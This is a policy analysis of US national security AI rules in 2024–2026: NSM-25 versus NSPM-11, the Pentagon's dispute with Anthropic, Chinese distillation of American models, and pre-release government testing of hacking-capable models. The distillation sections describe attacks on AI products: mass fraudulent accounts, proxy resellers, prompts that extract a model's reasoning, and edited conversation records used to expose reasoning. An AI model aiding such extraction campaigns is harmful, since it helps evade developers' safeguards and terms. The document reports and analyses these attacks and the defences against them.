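A longer list covered "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people by their biometrics in real time for military or police action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to write a risk assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It should not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, for example when it would block a critical operation. According to AGORA's text of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the officer had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year.

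The framework left the regulation of autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For many systems, it also requires senior officials to approve both development and fielding.

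Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, two days before the first large batch of tasks fell due. Trump then left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months. Any reports the agencies wrote on how much they did in that time went to the White House.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump's officials set out their own approach in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). Marco Rubio signed it as national security adviser, along with Trump's science adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

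The plan kept CAISI, the testing body, and much of its earlier work. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks, and examine Chinese models for security flaws and conformity with Communist Party talking points. The news site Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI was also to work with industry on standards and tools for teams that respond to AI incidents.

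The NSC's main task was to help assess foreign frontier AI projects. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists this as shared work with the Energy Department and CAISI. The NSC also had a role in writing security standards for AI data centres and in exploring whether exported chips could report their location. A researcher at IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the proposals for high-security military data centres and a proving ground for the Pentagon's AI. Both proposals reappeared a year later in NSPM-11.

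These were recommendations without deadlines. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) praised the section on evaluating frontier models but pointed out that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did.

### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance", so it also removes the framework of prohibited uses. The new memorandum is much shorter than NSM-25 and has four pillars.

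Adoption means giving national security staff the newest frontier models "without delay". Adaptation means buying commercial or open-source products from many suppliers, and building systems inside the government only when those products are inadequate.

Assurance means that a system must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing outside them. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system.

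The accountability provisions forbid the agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and make commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying those limits.

The assurance provision that matters most to companies requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is demanding for software that companies usually run on their own servers, because whoever runs a server can switch it off. The surest way to comply is to run a copy of the model on machines that the government controls. It is less clear how the rule applies to a model that its developer trained to refuse certain requests. Those refusals could count as preventing use, or as a property of the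 product that the government chose to buy.

Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end their contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with these policies. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract and can make it liable for the cost of a replacement. They can also terminate for convenience, which means the government ends the contract and pays for the work done so far. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it in writing to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days.

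Trump attached deadlines of 90 and 120 days to eleven tasks.

| Due | Task | Officials responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary |
| 3 September 2026 | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, budget director |
| 3 September 2026 | Issue a classified annex | Not named |
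| 3 September 2026 | Plan for enough computing power, with high-security facilities and a test range | Science adviser, budget director |
| 3 October 2026 | Revise purchasing so that the newest models arrive quickly from several vendors | Defense secretary, director of national intelligence, agency heads |
| 3 October 2026 | Form partnerships to protect American AI from theft | Defense and energy secretaries, director of national intelligence, NSA director |
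| 3 October 2026 | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | Defense and energy secretaries, director of national intelligence, NSA director |
| 3 October 2026 | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October 2026 | Introduce an AI training curriculum | Director of national intelligence, defense secretary |
| 3 October 2026 | Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of national intelligence, defense secretary, NSA director |
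| 3 October 2026 | Submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI | Defense secretary through the NSA, director of national intelligence |

The partnerships against theft are voluntary for the companies. The government can offer them intelligence on threats, help with vetting staff, joint exercises in which experts attack a model or its defences, and better protection for data centres. It can also help them guard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

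Trump also told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. This covers chips, models, applications and AI policy, wherever they threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department has to work out how to share the findings with allies, and neither task has a deadline.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The rules on disabling systems and ending contracts respond to a dispute that began in January 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

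Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

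The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic wanted to rule out. It objected to a supplier having a say in how the military used AI. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose the air force's missions, and in the Pentagon's view elected officials and the law should set the limits on military AI. It also feared that a company with strong views about how its model was used might restrict or alter the model during an operation.

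Anthropic replied that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy large amounts of data on Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI makes it practical to combine that data into profiles of whole populations. The company also denied that it could switch off or alter a model running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

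Anthropic was right that the word "lawful" did not resolve its two concerns, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and much of what most people would call mass surveillance may be legal. The Pentagon had the stronger argument about who should address those concerns. A contract clause binds only one customer of one company, and that customer can turn to other suppliers. The Pentagon did so in May, when it agreed to put the products of eight other AI companies on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

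A company that turns down a contract term is not necessarily a threat to the supply chain. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed with foreign suppliers such as Huawei and the Russian software company Kaspersky in mind. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked a parallel designation under a different statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The 2018 act covers sabotage by "any person", and companies can contest decisions under it only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

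On 25 September 2026 that court upheld the exclusion 2–1, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk of the kind the act covers. Karen Henderson dissented. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company was weighing its options that day. It has until at least 24 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

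The ruling also affects companies that are not in dispute with the Pentagon. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon a more ordinary remedy for the next such dispute, because an agency can end a contract without declaring anyone a security risk. The ban on disabling systems addresses the fear that a supplier might interfere during an operation. It is debatable whether the ban also forbids suppliers from writing limits on use into contracts. The memorandum refers to a company's "capability" to prevent use, whereas a contract clause gives the company a right to complain or sue, not the ability to shut a system off. Hegseth's January instruction covers contract terms directly.

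### How much changed

Set side by side, the two memoranda overlap more than the White House's account suggests.

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models before public release | AI Safety Institute leads voluntary tests; NSA and Energy Department run classified ones | Absent; Executive Order 14409 deals with it |
| Tests of AI that agencies use | Agencies test, under the framework's minimum practices | Agencies test, with standard methods from the Pentagon, NSA and intelligence director |
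| Forbidden uses | Nine specific bans | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance |
| What a waiver does | Exempts an AI system from a safeguard | Exempts a company from losing its contracts |
| Suppliers | Easier entry for companies new to government contracts | Several vendors at once, none able to disable a system |
| Theft from AI companies | Better intelligence on threats, government help where necessary | Adds joint exercises, staff vetting and support for data-centre security |
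| Intelligence on foreign AI | Focus on threats to the American AI industry | Foreign AI technology, uses and policy more broadly |
| Talent | Attract foreign specialists | Special pay and a reserve of outside experts |
| International rules | One of three main aims | Absent, apart from sharing findings with allies |
| Main recipient of reports | National security adviser | Science adviser |

The White House fact sheet of June 2026 says NSM-25 "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The text of NSM-25 does not support this. In it, Biden told a working group to simplify purchasing so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems". Claude did become the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks for a time, but this resulted from how the department and its contractors bought AI under both presidents.

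NSPM-11 moved reporting lines away from the NSC. NSM-25 had required seven departments and agencies to report on their work to the president, through the national security adviser, every year for at least five years. The adviser also received the yearly results of the safety tests and an inventory of high-impact uses. NSPM-11 requires no such yearly reports. The science adviser receives the reports on exceptions, the joint strategy on AI risk and the new testing methods. The national security adviser receives only the first two, and shares the strategy with the budget director and the national cyber director. The change is consistent with the NSC's loss of much of its staff the year before.

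Experts disagree about how much the change matters. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change. Both presidents wanted faster adoption and human responsibility through the chain of command, and the Pentagon already expected to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. He doubts that people will trust this White House to enforce its own accountability language, and asks what the country gains by depriving itself of Anthropic's technology. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the same text as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed.

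Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the main change is in testing. In his half of the article, he contrasts Biden's use of a civilian standards body with a new approach that brings testing in-house and makes assurance a condition of the contract. The approaches do differ, but less than he suggests, because there were always two sets of tests. The AI Safety Institute tested whether releasing a model would endanger the public, while NSM-25 explicitly left each agency to judge whether a model was fit for its own national security work. NSPM-11 strengthens the agencies' tests and leaves public-safety testing to Executive Order 14409. Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

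Nguyen also thinks the dispute with Anthropic did not settle the hardest question, which is who has the authority to decide what military AI may do. He wants Congress to write the limits on surveillance and weapons into law. A statute would address both Anthropic's complaint that the law has fallen behind and the Pentagon's objection to private companies making the rules.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is the harshest of these critics. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC complains that Trump removed the framework's bans and safeguards and put nothing comparable in their place. It also objects that the memorandum promises to protect the privacy of "American citizens", when constitutional rights and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. EPIC is right about the law, which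 a presidential memorandum cannot change, but officials who follow the memorandum may still act on its narrower wording.

Some of the nine bans, such as those on suppressing free speech and on discrimination, repeated existing law. Others went further, such as the ban on inferring religion or politics from biometric data, and these broader bans have lapsed unless an agency keeps its own version. NSPM-11 orders a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate. Those rules still require risk assessments and testing for high-impact uses. Horowitz's reading will look right if the new policy follows them closely, and EPIC's will if it does not.

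### The deadlines of September and October 2026

That policy and the revised directive on autonomous weapons were both due on 3 September. Most of the eleven tasks lead to internal or classified documents, which Trump did not require anyone to publish, so outsiders can check few of the deadlines.

The directive is the easiest to check, because the Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions. No new version had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after it was due. Hegseth may have signed one without announcing it, or the department may be stuck on definitions. Tan (2026) discussed that problem in July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, arguing that the department should update its existing definitions rather than replace them. At the time, there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

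The Pentagon is organising the forces that will use such weapons without waiting for the rules. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

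Staffing for oversight has moved more slowly. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The Pentagon assigned the office that job in 2022, so the shortage cannot be blamed on NSPM-11, but the memorandum adds to the work without providing money for staff.

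## Chinese copying of US models by distillation, and the US response

NSPM-11 tells the security agencies to help American AI companies guard against distillation. The companies say Chinese competitors are using enormous amounts of output from American models to train their own. If distillation is how Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, chip controls leave open an important way to catch up.

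### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and picks one. A company that owns a large "teacher" model can save all those probabilities and train a smaller "student" to reproduce them, by minimising

loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

at each step. Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. AI companies do this routinely to make cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

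A competitor normally sees only the finished text, so it learns less from each answer, but the answers are still valuable. A developer can have the stronger model produce worked solutions to hard problems, grade attempts by the developer's own model, or write thousands of new exercises. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI had already paid for the costly part, developing a model that could solve such problems.

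OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Breaking these terms is a matter of contract, and distillation is not in itself illegal. The word "theft", which many American officials use, is harder to justify, because the US Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote on its own, and American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

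### The accusations

OpenAI began investigating DeepSeek soon after the Chinese company released R1 in January 2025. In a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of continuing to distil its models by increasingly elaborate methods. OpenAI also warned that copied models often lose their safeguards against misuse in biology and chemistry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

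On 23 February, Anthropic said three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a scoring guide. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

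The developers reached American models through proxy services that resell access. Anthropic says one service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. The company identified the developers partly from request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check this because they do not have the logs. The totals may also include some ordinary work, since Chinese engineers also use Claude to write software.

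Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June to two senators, as reported in Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 a day per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a company that examines accounts one at a time would struggle to spot the activity.

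Freifeld notes that in April the White House accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build its new model, Kimi K3 (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

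### The Chinese replies

DeepSeek had already denied the original charge in exchanges with referees that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages used to train R1's base model, V3, could have contained text from such models. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the 2026 accusations.

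*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, answered Kratsios with a joke. Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by building a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable had first gone on sale on 9 June, five weeks before K3's release, and Anthropic had then withdrawn it for some weeks. Five weeks is too short to train a model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, from scratch, but long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stage of training. Fable may therefore have improved K3, but it cannot have been K3's foundation. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, complained that Kratsios had offered no evidence.

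China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless in July and again in September. According to the state news agency Xinhua (相 2026, *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*), the ministry said distillation was a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for punishing Chinese companies. The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models. They do, but distilling DeepSeek's R1 breaks no terms, because its licence expressly allows it.

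The ministry had a better point about American interests. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) that nearly 200 US startups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. Chinese officials were less combative in private. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

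### The hearing of April 2026

At the select committee's hearing of 16 April, titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", two of the witnesses disagreed about how much of China's progress was stolen.

Yusuf Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. In his testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) said Chinese AI development was "largely founded on the distillation of frontier American AI models". His main evidence was that the best Chinese models consistently trail the American ones by a few months. He thought independent innovation was very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, whereas copying each new American model would naturally do so. Later in the testimony, he conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

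Mahmood also discussed ordinary espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of the company's AI secrets. Mahmood worried more about spies stealing a model's parameters, because they would then have the whole model and could run it immediately, while a distiller has to train its own. He asked Congress to set up well-staffed AI offices in government, and wanted officials and the companies to develop standards together for defending against distillation.

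Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed that the campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them. But Chan (2026) told the committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had made real innovations. DeepSeek, for example, had developed a form of sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a text to each other, and Z.AI had adopted it. Moonshot had published a design that handles texts of up to a million tokens at much lower cost. Chan attributed China's progress to efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. He wanted to keep the export controls but focus mainly on strengthening American AI.

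Chan made the stronger argument. A developer that reads the leaders' papers, hires from the same pool of researchers and gets its chips a little later would also trail by a fairly steady margin. Mahmood's seven-month lag is an average since 2023, but the US government dates the large distillation campaigns only from late 2024, so something else must have kept Chinese developers competitive before then.

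### What Washington has done

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Kratsios issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, from his science office rather than the NSC. In it he promised to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways of holding the distillers accountable, The Next Web reported. A commentary in Lawfare dismissed the plan as "a little governmental fist-shaking". Kratsios acknowledged that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

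In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published the most detailed government account of the copying, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added StepFun and Z.AI to the four developers that Anthropic had named, and said Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns. They advised American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, to share what they find, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could hurt honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake.

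The agencies went further than Mahmood and called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. But their evidence on DeepSeek is careless. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025, and most of the others are also newer than the original R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3 until the end of 2025, which may explain some of the mismatch, but the agencies' dates are still wrong.

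The US government has been slower to punish anyone. Freifeld reported that in June the Commerce Department was holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged the company a security risk. By mid-October the department had listed nobody over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

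Putting a company on the Entity List would probably not stop it from distilling US models, because existing export controls do not cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Fortune*. A distiller needs accounts with access to the model rather than shipments of goods. BIS listed Z.AI in January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, but the three agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 alone.

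American companies' own defences seem to have achieved more. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the company was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that facilitated distillation, as Seth reported. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation with Claude, a technique that can expose the model's reasoning.

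In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which suggests Z.AI had been relying on the outputs of American models. But the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

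### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains some of the best evidence for both sides. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained its V3 base model without giving it worked examples to imitate. The model attempted many mathematics and coding problems, and a program rewarded correct results. Its score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. V3 may have already picked up some outputs from American models on the web, but it did not improve that much by copying answers.

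DeepSeek then compared two ways of improving a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters. Trial-and-error training brought its score to 47% on the same test. Training it on answers from R1 brought the score to 72.6% and took far less computation, which makes a stronger model's answers useful to a developer with few chips. The researchers added that going beyond the current limits might still require more powerful base models and more trial-and-error training, neither of which distillation provides.

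If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude yielded 2,000 tokens, the total was 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The broad knowledge in a base model therefore has to come from elsewhere, and training one takes a lot of chips. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in a later stage of R1's training, and MiniMax had 16 times that many exchanges with Claude. Distillation could therefore supply much of the training that makes a base model good at coding and agentic tasks. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax targeted coding and tool use.

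American officials and people in the Chinese industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chhabra estimates the American lead at six to nine months and thinks it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. Even by his estimate, Chinese developers would be at most a year and a half behind without distillation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their work is "largely founded" on it.

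Chhabra's employer, Anthropic, also has something to gain from the tighter export controls it wants, which would hold back competitors that sell similar services for much less. But it was preparing to go public when it accused Alibaba, which gave it good reason not to advertise that rivals can copy its product with fake accounts. I therefore trust the accusers more on whether distillation happened than on how much it matters.

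Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. This is only half right, because although the distiller needs chips to train its own model, American data centres generate the answers it trains on, so it can do more with the chips it has.

If Chinese developers slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the new safeguards against distillation or the US rule on renting chips abroad was responsible. The rule took effect in November, only weeks after Anthropic tightened its defences. Without that overlap, a slowdown might have shown that Chinese models depended on answers from US models.

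## Government testing of new frontier models under Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the Trump administration became interested in when new AI models go on sale and who may use them first, because the newest models had become alarmingly good at breaking into computers. In Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, Trump invited developers to let the government examine such models before release, but disclaimed any power to require this. By the end of June, officials were influencing who could use new models.

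### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held back its general release, having discovered that the model was an unintentionally powerful hacking tool. Anthropic said it had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that a program's own developers do not know about. Mythos could often also write exploits, the code an attacker needs to turn such flaws into access to a machine.

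Anthropic gave the preview to about 150 organisations that build or defend important software through Project Glasswing. The company hoped they would fix the flaws before criminals or foreign governments had an equally capable model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. AISI also tests whether models can carry out a long attack from start to finish on two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the easier one in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder one, which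 no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the easier one in 3 of 10. AISI points out that the networks were small and undefended and that the model began with a foothold inside, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-defended target such as a bank.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos’ cyber capabilities, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

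The most alarming claim is a second-hand account from Senator Mark Warner. He said on 11 June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him privately that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test on government networks. The NSA had not confirmed this when IBTimes UK published *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. If Warner repeated Rudd's account accurately, it explains the government's alarm better than benchmark results do.

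### The draft that Trump refused to sign

By May the White House had drafted an order asking developers to give the government access to such models 90 days early. Trump was due to sign it in the Oval Office on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He thought the order "could have been a blocker" and did not want to get in the way of the US lead, telling reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," according to Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*. In Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), people familiar with the matter instead attributed the postponement to several technology executives being unable to attend.

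Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying releases.

Thirty days may not be long enough to test a model. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien quote Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who notes that outside evaluators working with the companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time allowed. During those 30 days, the government's testers must also use the model to find vulnerabilities in the government's own systems.

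### What the order provides

In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they may also withhold them.

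Models qualify based only on their hacking skill, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone designing a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Bearman wants the government to widen the test to include biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and the automation of AI research.

The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. The partners get the model before the public does, although press accounts often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. The order does not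 limit how long the partners may have the model first, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

He also ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, and CISA to help places such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for clearinghouse funding in its 2027 budget. The service also warns that a government office holding sensitive details of many models would be a target for spies.

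The last clause of the section on models, which developers cared about most, provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Trump gave up little by conceding this. A commentary in Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none.

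### OpenAI's restricted launch

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for some weeks. OpenAI was about to launch its next series, GPT-5.6, and had been showing it to the government for about a month.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser had requested the limited release. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, used milder language, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

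The model met OpenAI's standards for general release with safeguards. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the most powerful version found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", and that it had agreed to the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. The administration had given its approval by 8 July.

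The benchmark and the framework were not due until August, so officials had no finished procedure to apply. The order gives the two offices that made the request only an advisory role. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it was negotiating with whichever officials had influence with the president.

### The clearinghouse

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It addresses the problem of duplicate and mistaken reports of software flaws, which models like Mythos make worse. If a hundred companies scan the same free software library with similar models, its volunteer maintainers get a hundred reports of the same flaws. A clearinghouse can divide up the scanning, check that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. It can also help patches reach hospitals and power companies quickly, before attackers use the published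 patches to find the flaws.

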